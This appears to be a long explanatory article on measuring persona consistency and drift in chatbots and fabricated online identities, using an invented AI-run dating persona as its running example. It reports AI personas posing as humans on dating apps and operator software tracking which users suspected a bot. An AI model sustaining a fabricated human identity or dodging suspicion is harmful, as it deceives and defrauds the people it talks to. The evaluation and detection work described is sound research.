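# Measuring persona consistency and character drift in long conversations and across fabricated online identities

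## What persona consistency is and why false identities are scored for it

Persona consistency is the degree to which a speaker presents the same identity over time. The speaker may be a chatbot with a name and a hometown, a language model standing in for a survey respondent, or an invented person on a dating app. Researchers who build chatbots began to measure it because early chatbots were bad at it. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) cites one that said "i'm a lawyer" and then, when the user asked what it did, answered "i'm a doctor".

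A *persona* is the identity a speaker presents, made up of biographical facts, views, traits and manner of speaking. An AI system usually works from a *persona profile*, a written description that the model receives before the conversation starts. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) uses "persona" for the description itself, a first-person backstory. The distinction between persona and profile matters for a *fabricated identity*, a persona that somebody passes off as a real person though no such person exists, because the people who talk to it never see the profile.

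Dana is an invented example of a persona that an AI system runs on a dating app and a photo-sharing site. Her profile has five sentences: "I am 34. I work as a school nurse in Leeds. I have one younger brother. I don't drink. I'm shy with people I don't know." Within a day, a match asks about holidays, and Dana replies that she broke her wrist skiing at nineteen. This is a *self-disclosed fact*, something the persona says about itself in conversation, whether or not it is in the profile. After a few weeks, unplanned facts like this one far outnumber the five sentences in her profile.

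A *contradiction* is two or more claims that cannot all be true of one person at the times they refer to. In week one the match asks whether Dana has any pets, and she writes, "No, never had one." In week three she writes, "Sorry, I was at the vet with my cat, I've had her since 2019." These messages contradict each other because she now claims to have had the cat since before week one. If she had written that she picked up a kitten yesterday, both messages could be true.

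*Drift* is a gradual change in the persona's answers, traits or style that the conversation doesn't explain. In week one the match asks how her day was and Dana answers, "Long. Two nosebleeds and a fire drill." In week six she answers the same question with "It was such a rewarding day, thank you for asking! How can I brighten yours?" The facts about Dana haven't changed, but the shy nurse now sounds like a customer-service assistant. Drift can be hard to judge because people do warm up over six weeks, and a scorer has to decide how much of the warming the conversation explains. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which measures how models with assigned personas change over long dialogues, addresses a related problem. It also runs the same model with no persona, to separate changes common to all long conversations from changes in the character.

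Researchers also disagree about how strictly to define contradiction. Welleck and colleagues count any two utterances that the same persona is unlikely to produce, so looking forward to a basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events. This catches many slips that a strictly logical definition would miss, but it also penalises people for being unusual. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity* gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about grid stability. Her answer is improbable given the rest of her profile, but it is her true position. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, a system that questions AI personas automatically, leave preferences, values, personality and speaking style out of their scores because real people combine traits that seem to clash and talk differently in different settings. The strict definition suits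 facts. Style and traits then fall under drift, which is judged by a trend over many answers because a single odd one proves little.

### Four things a persona can be consistent with

"Consistent" needs an object, and Dana has four candidates.

| Dana should agree with | Example of a failure | What an evaluator needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Her profile | She describes the wine she had on Friday | The profile |
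| Her own earlier statements | She has owned a cat since 2019, having never had a pet | The whole conversation so far |
| The outside world | She trained at a nursing college that never existed | A search engine or public records |
| Her statements on other accounts | She moved to Leeds last spring on the dating app, and has lived there ten years on the photo site | Both accounts, and grounds for linking them |

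A model that succeeds on one row may still fail on the next. It could follow all five sentences of the profile for a month and still give Dana's brother three different names, because the profile doesn't include his name.

Agreement with the profile is the easiest to score because the evaluator has a short, fixed list of sentences to check against. Welleck and colleagues concentrated on it too. Their data included pairs of utterances by the same speaker, but their experiments used only pairs that included a profile sentence. For a fabricated identity, this is probably the least informative of the four checks, since a match on the dating app can compare Dana's messages with each other and with whatever a search turns up, but can't see the profile. Testing only agreement with the profile shows whether the model follows its instructions.

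Kim and colleagues, who work without access to the profile, call agreement with one's own earlier statements *internal consistency* and agreement with real-world facts *external consistency*. Their example of an external failure is a simulated student who names a university that does not offer her degree subject. The external check covers the institutions, places and organisations that a persona mentions but not claims about the speaker, which is an important limit for false identities. Dana passes if she names a real nursing college, even though she never went there. Outside evidence can test claims about the speaker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes a supposed American freelance writer whose Instagram account was based in Iran, according to Instagram's transparency information.

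Kim and colleagues add *retest consistency*, the share of repeated questions that receive the same answer as before. This is one way to check a persona against its own earlier statements. For example, the evaluator asks Dana's age at the start and again at the end. None of their measures covers the last row of the table, because each interview takes place in one session with one persona, which leaves no other accounts to compare.

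### The context window

Much of the trouble with long conversations arises because a language model keeps no running memory of a chat. For each reply, software supplies the text of the conversation so far, and the model computes the next words from that text. The *context window* is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and three English words are roughly four tokens. Text outside the window does not affect the reply.

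Suppose Dana and one match exchange 200 messages a day, averaging 20 words each. That is 4,000 words, or about 5,300 tokens, a day. A context window of 128,000 tokens, a common size in 2024, would fill up in 24 days. A window of a million tokens would hold about six months of messages, so capacity is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Computation is still an obstacle, because each reply requires more of it as the text gets longer. Dana also has other matches and a photo site, each with its own text.

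Systems that run long conversations therefore often supply the recent messages in full and a summary of everything older. Summaries lose detail, so one may record that Dana talked about her family but omit her brother's name. When the match later asks for the name, the model has nothing to look up and may well generate a plausible new one. This looks like a liar losing track of her story, but the cause is the missing text. A test short enough to fit inside the context window cannot produce this failure, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the persona will still be consistent in week five.

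Memory is only part of persona consistency. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) separates "remembering" from "being like the same persona" and argues that no single memory score captures whether a model is like the same persona. It lists fact retrieval as one component, along with judgement about time, compliance with set rules, language style, and behaviour at the boundaries of the role. Dana in week six, with her rewarding day, might answer every question about her past correctly.

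### How software finds a contradiction

Reading six weeks of Dana's messages to find mentions of a cat is tedious, so evaluators use software to do it in one of two ways.

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If the premise is "I have one younger brother", then "I have a sibling" follows from it (entailment), "I work nights" has no bearing on it (neutral), and "I'm an only child" contradicts it. Welleck and colleagues turned dialogue consistency into this task by pairing a speaker's utterances with its profile sentences, or with its other utterances, and labelling each pair.

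Checking sentences in pairs relies on the stated assumption that every contradiction lies within a single pair. Suppose Dana says on different days that she is 34, that she qualified as a nurse at 22, and that she has been qualified for nine years. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because 34 minus 22 is 12, not nine. A program that reads two sentences at a time will miss this contradiction.

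An *LLM judge* is a language model used to score another model's output, and it can read more than two sentences. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the judge the conversation so far and the speaker's next line. The judge must write one sentence of reasoning and list the speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one, or return an empty list if none do. Kim and colleagues likewise have their judge compare each answer with everything the persona has said before, so it can catch contradictions like the one over Dana's qualifications. But the evaluator now depends on a second language model, which makes its own mistakes and has its own context window.

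### From friendly chatbots to invented people

Many of these measures trace back to one dataset, PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They wrote that chatbots lacked a consistent personality and an explicit long-term memory, and often answered "I don't know". Part of the problem was that a model trained on thousands of different speakers ends up as an average of them. To build PersonaChat, crowdworkers wrote 1,155 short profiles of at least five sentences each, in the style of "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers, in pairs, each received a profile and chatted in character to get to know one another. This produced 10,907 dialogues containing 162,064 messages, which a model could train on together with the profiles. Besides reducing self-contradiction, Zhang and colleagues wanted to make chatbots more specific and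 more engaging.

To see whether it worked, they had people chat with the models, about 100 dialogues per model, and rate the consistency of the other speaker from 1 to 5. The instructions gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. The raters also saw two profiles and guessed which one belonged to their partner. For the stronger type of model, which picks its replies from a stock of human-written messages, the results were these:

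| Speaker | Consistency (1–5) | Correct guesses of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Human playing a profile | 4.36 | 95% |
| Model with a profile | 3.44 | 81% |
| Same model without a profile | 3.36 | 59% |

The profile made the model much easier to recognise but barely changed its rated consistency. Individual ratings varied by about 1.3 points, so with 100 dialogues a gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with profiles came across as more consistent. The averages do differ in that direction, but they support the conclusion only weakly. Already in 2018, then, making a model sound like Dana did not ensure that it would avoid contradicting Dana. The people in the human row were acting a part they had just read, so 4.36 is not a *human baseline* in the sense of the score real people get on the same test when they answer truthfully about themselves.

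PersonaChat was built for pleasant small talk between strangers, but romance scams and influence operations also depend on keeping up an identity. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes romance scam operators who maintain fabricated personal histories for weeks or months. Influence operations use invented people too, such as the freelance writer with the Iranian Instagram account, who was one of seven fabricated journalists.

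AI systems already run identities like these in large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 500 each, compared with seven or eight per speaker in PersonaChat. Anthropic gives no figure for how consistent the personas were, but it reports that the operators' software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

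People score false identities for practical reasons. Before releasing a model, an AI developer may want to know whether it could maintain Dana's identity for two months. A platform's fraud team may want to know whether Dana's contradictions would expose her. Both will use existing measures from dialogue research, but these were built for cooperative chatbots and may not show whether a false identity would withstand scrutiny.

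There is some reason to hope so, since a previously unmentioned cat is the same error in a chatbot and in a scam. But an average PersonaChat dialogue had about 15 messages of at most 15 words each, on a single channel, with a partner who had no reason to be suspicious. Kim and colleagues took their method from a declassified report on secret-police interrogation, but even they built it to vet stand-ins for research participants. Dana has to stay consistent for weeks, and probably in more than one place, since threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Unlike a benchmark's audience, hers also varies in how it treats a slip. A match who badly wants her to be real may accept that she forgot to mention the cat, while for an investigator that slip is enough reason to start checking the nursing college.

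## Recording what a persona has claimed about itself

To compare Dana's statements, the evaluator first turns her transcripts into a *claim record*, a dated list of every factual claim she has made and the account she used. Every later score depends on this record. If the evaluator leaves out a claim, the scoring will miss any contradiction that involves it, and misreading a claim can produce a contradiction that isn't in the messages.

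### Splitting messages into single claims

Suppose Dana posts on a forum, "Moved here in 2015 for my first school job. My brother still thinks I'm mad." The evaluator needs to record at least three claims: Dana moved to Leeds in 2015, she took her first school job in 2015, and she has a brother. Each is an *atomic claim*, the smallest proposition that can be true or false independently. This definition comes from *CIG* (2026), a method for measuring how much new information a discussion produces. If Dana later says she moved in 2018, the claim about her brother still stands.

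Each entry also has to make sense outside its conversation. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in chatbot conversations, gives the example "It was released in 2010", which nobody can check without knowing that "it" is the first iPad. In Dana's post, "here" has to become "Leeds". This rewriting can introduce errors, since she might have meant her street. The record layout in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, therefore seems worth copying. It stores a short normalised fact with a pointer to its source message, so a person can check the original when two entries conflict.

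Existing instructions for extracting claims differ on whether to include inferences. *CIG* includes unstated claims that a listener would confidently infer, while *SGMem* (2025), a memory system for chatbots, forbids any inference beyond the text. If Dana writes "My ex-husband got the house", *SGMem*'s rule leaves out that she was once married, which makes a later "I've never been married" harder to catch. But if she writes "The kids ran me ragged today", a looser rule may record that she has children, when she is a school nurse talking about pupils. A sensible compromise is to record an inference only when the message couldn't be true without it, and to mark the entry as inferred.

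A persona's record should also keep hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". *CIG* removes them, which suits its purpose, but in a persona's record "I think it was 2015" followed by "it was 2016" is an ordinary lapse of memory, and without the hedge it would become a contradiction.

### What each entry holds

Here are four invented entries from Dana's record:

| Claim | Date said | Period it refers to | Account | Source |
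|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana works as a school nurse | 2 March | Present | Professional profile | Profile |
| Dana has one younger brother | 3 March | Present | Forum | Profile |
| Dana broke her wrist skiing | 3 March | When she was 19 | Messaging app | Conversation |
| Dana was in York | 9 March | 7 March | Messaging app | Conversation |

The record needs both the date of the message and the date the claim refers to, because people talk about times other than the present. On 9 March, Dana wrote "I was in York on Saturday", which the evaluator recorded as a claim about 7 March. Without that second date, nobody would notice that she had also claimed to be at home in Leeds that day.

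The last column records whether a claim comes from the written persona profile or came up only in conversation. Models add facts of the second kind even when told not to. *MoBayes* (2026) tests a medical decision system on simulated patients that were told to express uncertainty about anything missing from their profiles, yet they sometimes gave plausible answers anyway. If Dana contradicts a profile entry, the model has failed to follow its instructions, whereas contradicting a conversation entry means it has been inconsistent about something it made up. An outside investigator has to leave this column blank because they have no profile to check.

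An evaluator should never overwrite an old claim with a new one. *ContextFact* (2026), another chatbot memory system, keeps conflicting claims side by side with their source or date unless the dialogue resolves the conflict. A claim record should keep them even after Dana corrects herself, because the correction is part of the evidence. If she repeats a claim on the same account, the evaluator adds a date to the existing entry, so that saying "I'm 34" ten times doesn't improve her score. The same claim on another account gets its own entry so that the accounts can be compared later.

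### Scoring character one sentence at a time

Splitting text into small units helps with traits as well as facts. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score for a whole response hides lapses within it. They split each response into sentences and have GPT-4o score each one from 1 to 5 on a personality trait, dropping sentences that express no trait.

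Suppose Dana posts four sentences about a staff party. Three are very introverted and score 1, and in the fourth she leads the karaoke, which scores 5. The average is 2, which counts as introverted, so a single score for the post would pass it. Shin and colleagues calculate three numbers instead. *Atomic accuracy* is the share of sentences that fall in the target range:

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{atom}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_{\text{target}})$$

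Here *n* is the number of scored sentences, *s* is a sentence's score, and **1**(…) equals 1 if the score falls in the target range and 0 otherwise. For an introvert, the range runs from 1 to just under 2.33, so Dana gets 3/4, or 0.75.

*Internal consistency* measures how much the scores vary within one response. On a scale from 1 to 5 the formula reduces to

$$\text{IC}_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

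where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Dana's is 1.73, which gives 0.13 out of a possible 1. This is far harsher than her accuracy because the odd sentence lies at the opposite end of the scale.

Their version of retest consistency compares whole sets of scores where the usual version compares answers. They generate several responses to the same prompt and calculate the *earth mover's distance* between each pair, the least average movement that turns one set of scores into the other:

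$$\text{RC}_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}}{2}$$

Here *d̄* is the average distance over all pairs, and the result ranges from −1 to 1. If Dana's second attempt at the party post scored 1 throughout, a quarter of the scores would have moved four points, so the distance would be 1 and the consistency 0.5.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models on 15 personas, each with a high, neutral or low level of one of five traits. GPT-4o's atomic accuracy depended heavily on the persona and the task:

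| Level of the assigned trait | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (such as "extroverted") | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (such as "introverted") | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The interview questions name the trait more or less directly ("Are you quiet around strangers?"), which probably helps the model stay in character. So an evaluator who only interviews Dana may overestimate how shy she will seem in her posts. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences pushes models towards socially desirable traits, which would explain the weak results for low levels.

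Consistency is also a poor substitute for accuracy. When GPT-4o's persona was neither open- nor closed-minded, its social media posts scored 0.92 on retest consistency but only 0.03 on accuracy, because it consistently played an open-minded person instead.

To check the scoring, six people judged 250 pairs of sentences, choosing which sentence in each pair showed more of a trait. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait. That is good agreement, but GPT-4o had scored the two sentences in every pair differently, so the check didn't cover sentences it had scored the same.

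A claim record still needs a unit smaller than the sentence. "I'm 34 and I've been a nurse for twenty years" contains two conflicting claims, since Dana would have become a nurse at 14. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level scoring can miss such conflicts. Their scores also don't measure whether any biographical fact is correct.

### Fixed facts, changeable facts and preferences

After recording the claims, the evaluator sorts them by how they may change. A *fixed fact*, such as where Dana trained, can't change once it is true. A *changeable fact*, such as her job, can be true in March and false in April. A *preference* is a taste or an opinion. Some claims are harder to sort. Age changes predictably every year, so it is best to store it as a year of birth and treat it as fixed. "I don't drink" sounds like a preference, but it is a changeable fact because it describes what Dana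 does. Her shyness is a trait, which the worked example groups with preferences.

Besides the dating app and the photo site, Dana has a forum account, an account on a messaging app and a professional profile. In the worked example, whose numbers are all invented, an evaluator scores these three accounts for 28 days and ends up with 60 claims:

| Kind of claim | Example | What counts as an error | Claims on record |
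|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | She broke her wrist at 19 | Any different value | 30 |
| Changeable fact | She works as a school nurse | A different value for the same period | 18 |
| Preference | She can't stand camping | Nothing; it stays out of the count | 12 |

This leaves 48 checkable claims, of which 20 are on the forum, 16 in the messaging app and 12 on the professional profile.

The record leaves out preferences because, as Kim and colleagues point out, Dana can hate camping and still have had a lovely weekend in a tent. In its instructions for spotting contradictions, *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a project that simulates chatbot users, also exempts preferences, along with opinions, emotions, hypothetical statements, role-play and questions about other people. The last exemption is too broad for Dana because it covers not only a friend's job but also how many brothers she has, which is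 part of her own life story.

Excluding preferences discards a lot of material. *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue* (Zaitsev, 2026) labels 2,779 personal facts from Multi-Session Chat, a successor to PersonaChat with longer conversations, and 20.6% of them are preferences. If Dana loved dogs in week one and hated them in week four, a match would notice, but the contradiction count would not change, so the evaluator has to catch such changes with measures of drift.

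Claims are also harder to sort than they look in the table. When a second person independently labelled 315 of Zaitsev's facts, using eight categories plus a label for invalid entries, the two labellers agreed 78.1% of the time. "I enjoy playing guitar", for example, could be a preference, a routine or a characteristic. Three categories should be easier than eight, but the boundary between preferences and facts still determines which claims count at all. Two people should therefore sort at least part of the record and report how often they agree.

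Software makes similar mistakes. A small model that Zaitsev trained for the task scored 79.4% on categories, with rare and common ones weighted equally, while the best of five general-purpose language models scored 76.5%. Tense was a recurring problem. "I have lived in Alaska" doesn't show whether the speaker still lives there, and an evaluator most needs to know whether a changeable fact is still true.

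### Telling a new job from a mistake

Suppose that after two weeks as a school nurse, Dana writes, "Started at the hospital on Monday!" This is a legitimate change, so the evaluator enters an end date for the school job and adds an entry for the hospital job. If she had written, "I've been at the hospital for six years," that would contradict the record of her school job.

"Long shift on the ward today" is harder, because Dana hasn't said that she changed jobs and might be covering for someone. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful approach to such cases, a system called CORE that can accept new evidence, set it aside as unresolved, or ignore it as irrelevant or temporary. In one test, CORE applied an explicit and lasting change of preference immediately, but applied a tentative one only after confirmation. By the same logic, "I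 might leave school nursing" shouldn't change Dana's recorded job, and the ward shift should stay unresolved until she says more.

Under this rule, a persona could avoid ever contradicting itself by presenting every slip as a change. The evaluator should therefore count announced changes separately, because four new jobs in 28 days would be suspicious even if none of them overlapped.

### Rewarding the right kind of change

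Zhang, Li and colleagues also provide formulas for scoring whether a system keeps its facts up to date, but the persona they track is the user's. CORE maintains an assistant's profile of the user so that the assistant neither forgets a preference nor abandons it after one ambiguous remark. The profile consists of *slots*, such as diet or budget, and the system assigns a probability to each possible value of a slot. To score Dana, an evaluator has to fill the slots with her claims about herself and take the correct values from the claim record.

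*Slot accuracy* is the percentage of checks in which the most probable value is the correct one:

$$\text{SLOTACC} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{(j,t,k)\in S}\mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max_v b_{j,t}^{k}(v) = z_{j,t}^{k,\star}\right)$$

*S* is the set of all checks, each of which covers one slot *k* at one turn *t* of dialogue *j*. The probability that the system gives to value *v* is *b*, and *z*★ is the correct value. *Belief update accuracy* (BUA) applies the same test to a smaller set, *U*, of the moments when reliable evidence should change or confirm a value:

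$$\text{BUA} = \frac{100}{|U|}\sum_{(j,t,k)\in U}\mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max_v b_{j,t}^{k}(v) = z_{j,t}^{k,\star}\right)$$

Slot accuracy alone would reward a model that never changes its answers. Suppose an evaluator checks ten facts about Dana once a week for four weeks, and the only change is her new job, which she starts between the second and third checks. If the persona keeps giving her old job, "school nurse", and gets everything else right, it answers 38 of 40 checks correctly, for a slot accuracy of 95%. Its update accuracy is zero if *U* contains only the job change.

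However, *U* also includes confirmations, which weakens this protection. If we add nine moments when Dana only confirms an old fact, the same frozen persona scores 90%. Evaluators should report accuracy on real changes separately.

Zhang, Li and colleagues built the PERSIST benchmark to test their system, CORE, under ambiguity and social pressure. CORE's update accuracy on it was 71.7%, compared with 60.8% for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. CORE's slots mostly hold preferences, which Dana's contradiction count leaves out, so these figures don't show how well a model would keep track of her job or her brother.

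Their third formula measures how much probability the system gives to wrong values:

$$\text{DRIFT} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{(j,t,k)\in S}\left(1 - b_{j,t}^{k}(z_{j,t}^{k,\star})\right)$$

An evaluator who sees only Dana's messages doesn't have the probabilities that the DRIFT formula needs. Treating each answer as certain makes every *b* either 0 or 1, and DRIFT becomes 100 minus slot accuracy, which adds no information. A developer who can rerun the model can estimate these probabilities. If Dana names Leeds as her home in seven of ten reruns and York in three, slot accuracy counts the answer as fully correct, while DRIFT records an error of 0.3. Despite its name, DRIFT doesn't measure gradual change, because it averages over all the checks and would give the same result if Dana's 28 days were put in random order.

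## Detecting contradictions between statements

Once Dana's claims are in a dated list, the evaluator looks for ones that contradict each other. Researchers began using NLI classifiers for this in about 2018, and more recent work often uses an LLM judge instead. The classifiers' accuracy figures are outdated, but their results showed several ways of misreading a consistency score that apply equally to an LLM judge.

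### Making contradictions by rule

A classifier needs thousands of contradictions to learn from, and people seldom contradict themselves in ordinary chat. Welleck and colleagues therefore produced theirs by rule. For every profile sentence in PersonaChat, a crowdworker picked out a *triple* of subject, relation and object, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Software then attached the same triple to chat messages in which the speaker mentioned the same thing. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment, and a greeting paired with a profile sentence counted as neutral. Changing one part of a triple gave a contradiction:

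| Part changed | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (like, dislike) | "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" | "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden" |
| Object (short, tall) | "height is missing from my stature" | "i am 7 foot tall" |
| Number (3, 4) | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" | "i have a brother and four sisters" |

The rules produced 310,110 training pairs, but they rely on assumptions about people. For example, treating a change to the object of "has profession" as a contradiction is only right if nobody has two jobs, and Dana could be a school nurse who also teaches yoga on Sundays. To check the labels, Welleck and colleagues had three people judge each of 16,500 test pairs and kept a pair only if at least two agreed with the rule. This removed a quarter of all the test pairs and a third of the contradictions made by changing the object.

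The best classifier labelled 88% of the full test set correctly and 92% of the pairs that passed the check. A different classifier scored 90% on the pairs that passed after training on dialogue, but only 47% after training on an older dataset of image captions. Always giving the most common label would have scored 35%. A detector that works on one kind of text may therefore do little better than guessing on another, and Dana's forum posts aren't much like PersonaChat.

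Welleck and colleagues also gave a classifier the triples instead of the sentences, and its accuracy rose to 99.7%. A near-perfect score is expected because the labels came from the triples, but it does suggest that most of the errors came from working out what a sentence claims. That is a good reason to write the claim record carefully before comparing claims.

### Choosing among 31 replies

Many chatbots of the time picked each reply from a list of candidates, giving every candidate a score. Welleck and colleagues used their classifier to lower the score of any candidate that contradicted the profile:

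$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the candidate's original score, and *s*₁ and *s*ₖ are the scores of the candidates ranked first and *k*th. The term *c*ᵢ is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts a profile sentence, or zero if it finds no contradiction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 1 and *k* = 10, so a top-ranked reply fell to tenth place if the classifier was certain that it contradicted the profile.

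To measure the effect, they built a test in which the chatbot ranks 31 possible replies to the same conversation: the person's real reply, ten that agree with the profile, ten that contradict it, and ten random ones. Re-ranking cut the share of contradictory first choices from 32.5% to 9.0% on questions about what the speaker has, such as pets, from 17.6% to 4.1% on likes and dislikes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% on personal attributes.

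These results overstate how well the classifier works, because the same rules produced both the contradictory candidates and its training data. In a fairer test, people chatted with the bot and marked its contradictions. After adjustment for strict and lenient raters, the share of contradictory lines fell from 25% to 16%. With 100 conversations per version, the estimates had standard deviations of 8 and 6 points, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

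In *Will I Sound Like Me?*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) tested three stronger chatbots on 542 of these 31-candidate items, each with access to the profile. The table shows how often each kind of reply ranked first. The chance column gives the share expected from random picking, and the last row gives the remaining share.

| First choice | Chance | ControlSeq2Seq | TransferTransfo | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
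| The real reply | 3% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Agrees with the profile | 32% | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Contradicts the profile | 32% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Neither | 32% | 18% | 16% | 12% |

All three chatbots chose contradictory replies more often than they would have by chance. They had some ability to find the real reply, and they avoided irrelevant ones, so they were evidently following the topic of the conversation. But they did not prefer true statements on that topic to false ones.

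Kim, Kim and Kim traced this to single words. The chatbots ranked replies from lowest to highest *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. In one item, the profile describes a blonde girl with short hair, but the chatbot ranked a reply ending "Mine is brown" above the real reply. The word "brown" had a perplexity of 17, while "blonde" in the real reply had 462. Across the test, the contradicting words averaged 107 and their true counterparts 280. The models were mostly predicting what people in general would say and made little use of the profile.

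The contradictory replies that came first also shared slightly more wording with the profile than the real replies did, but less of its meaning. Measuring consistency by counting shared words would therefore have given the wrong replies higher scores. This mistake is easy to make with Dana, because "I have one younger brother" and "I have one younger sister" differ by a single word.

These chatbots date from 2019 and 2020, so current models may not do as badly. The test also measures how a model ranks sentences written by others, while an evaluator of Dana cares about what the model writes itself.

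### Contradictions that people wrote

Contradictions generated by rule cover only facts that fit into a triple. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write contradictions. Each worker continued part of an existing conversation so that the last line contradicted something earlier, then marked the lines involved. This produced 17,713 contradictory conversations. For the test data, the researchers kept only those that three other workers all judged contradictory and added an equal number of ordinary conversations. The resulting dataset, DECODE, includes contradictions unrelated to biography. In one, a speaker hopes the other person will stay in touch with some old friends, but soon advises forgetting them.

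Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using a classifier. One passes it the whole conversation as a single text, followed by the last line. The *utterance-based* method pairs the last line with each earlier line by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Here *u*ₙ is the last line, *S* is the set of the speaker's earlier lines, and *f* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that two lines contradict each other. A result above 0.5 counts as a contradiction. Because the classifier scores each pair separately, the evaluator can also see which earlier line it judged to contradict the last one.

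With the same training data, the two methods had these accuracies:

| Test conversations | Whole conversation | Utterance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Contradictions made by chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The last row explains the other two. Nie and colleagues took contradictory conversations and deleted the earlier lines that the last line conflicted with, so no contradiction remained. The whole-conversation classifier still reported a contradiction in about two-thirds of cases. It had apparently learned to recognise how crowdworkers write when they contradict themselves on purpose, which worked well on similar crowdworker text and badly on text from chatbots. An evaluator who tests a judge by planting contradictions in Dana's messages should expect a similar problem, and should include unplanned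 contradictions if any are available.

The utterance-based method ignores the other speaker, so it can miss contradictions that depend on context. When the match asks whether Dana has any pets and she replies "No, never had one", a classifier that sees only her reply can't tell what she never had, and may miss the conflict with the cat. Rewriting each message as a complete claim, as in the claim record, removes most of this problem.

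### Why rare contradictions cause false alarms

Half the conversations in those tests ended with a contradiction. Contradictions are much rarer in real conversations, so a flag is less likely to be correct. Nie and colleagues ran their best classifier over 764 raw conversations between people and chatbots, in which 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictions, or about 4%. It found 74% of them (its *recall*), but only 24% of the lines it flagged were real contradictions (its *precision*). That is about 1,180 flags, of which 280 were right and 900 wrong.

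The conversations had over 20 innocent lines for every contradiction, so even a modest error rate on innocent lines produced more false alarms than correct flags, although the classifier was no worse than on the balanced test. Precision in everyday use could be lower still, because Nie and colleagues had told some of the people to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves. The classifier also flagged 5.5% of the lines written by people in these conversations. A few flags on Dana's account aren't evidence of anything until the evaluator knows how many a real nurse's account would get.

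The classifier's average scores were more reliable than its individual flags. When Nie and colleagues compared chatbots, the average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. The classifier may therefore be good enough to show that one version of a persona is more consistent than another, but too unreliable to justify accusing Dana of a particular lie.

### A score that rewards agreement

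Counting contradictions leaves open how to treat a persona that avoids them by saying nothing about itself. One answer is the *C score*, which Kim, Kim and Kim credit to Madotto and colleagues (2019). It adds points for agreeing with the profile and subtracts points for contradicting it:

$$C(u) = \sum_{j} \text{NLI}(u, p_j)$$

A classifier compares the reply *u* with each profile sentence *p*ⱼ and returns 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. If Dana writes "I'm a school nurse in Leeds and I don't drink", her reply entails two of her five profile sentences and scores 2.

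Adding the scores hides contradictions. "Still a school nurse in Leeds, and celebrating with a glass of wine tonight" scores 1 for the job and −1 for the wine, which total 0. "How was your weekend?" also scores 0, so an evaluator looking only at the totals couldn't tell a reply that contradicts the profile from small talk.

*Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a different rule that has the same fault, but worse. It labels a reply as entailment if the reply entails any profile sentence, and checks for contradictions only if it doesn't, so Dana's message about nursing and wine would count as a success.

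Using this rule, they found that 48% of the human replies in PersonaChat's test set entailed the speaker's profile and 1.2% contradicted it, so an entailment-based score leaves out the roughly half that did neither. The 1.2% is probably a slight undercount, since a reply that did both was counted as entailment. When Song and colleagues asked people to judge consistency directly, the judges labelled most replies neutral, and the sample was too small to distinguish between the models.

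A higher C score therefore isn't always better. If Dana mentioned Leeds and her brother in every message, she would have an excellent C score, but most matches would find her odd. If each of the human replies above entailed exactly one profile sentence, people would average about 0.47. The three chatbots in the 31-candidate test averaged 0.45, 0.86 and 0.85 on PersonaChat. The comparison is rough, because the two papers used different classifiers and some human replies surely entailed more than one sentence, but the chatbots with the best scores may have been bringing up their profiles more often than people do.

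Like any comparison with the profile, the C score also misses contradictions about things the profile doesn't mention, such as Dana's cat.

### Three metrics for an LLM judge

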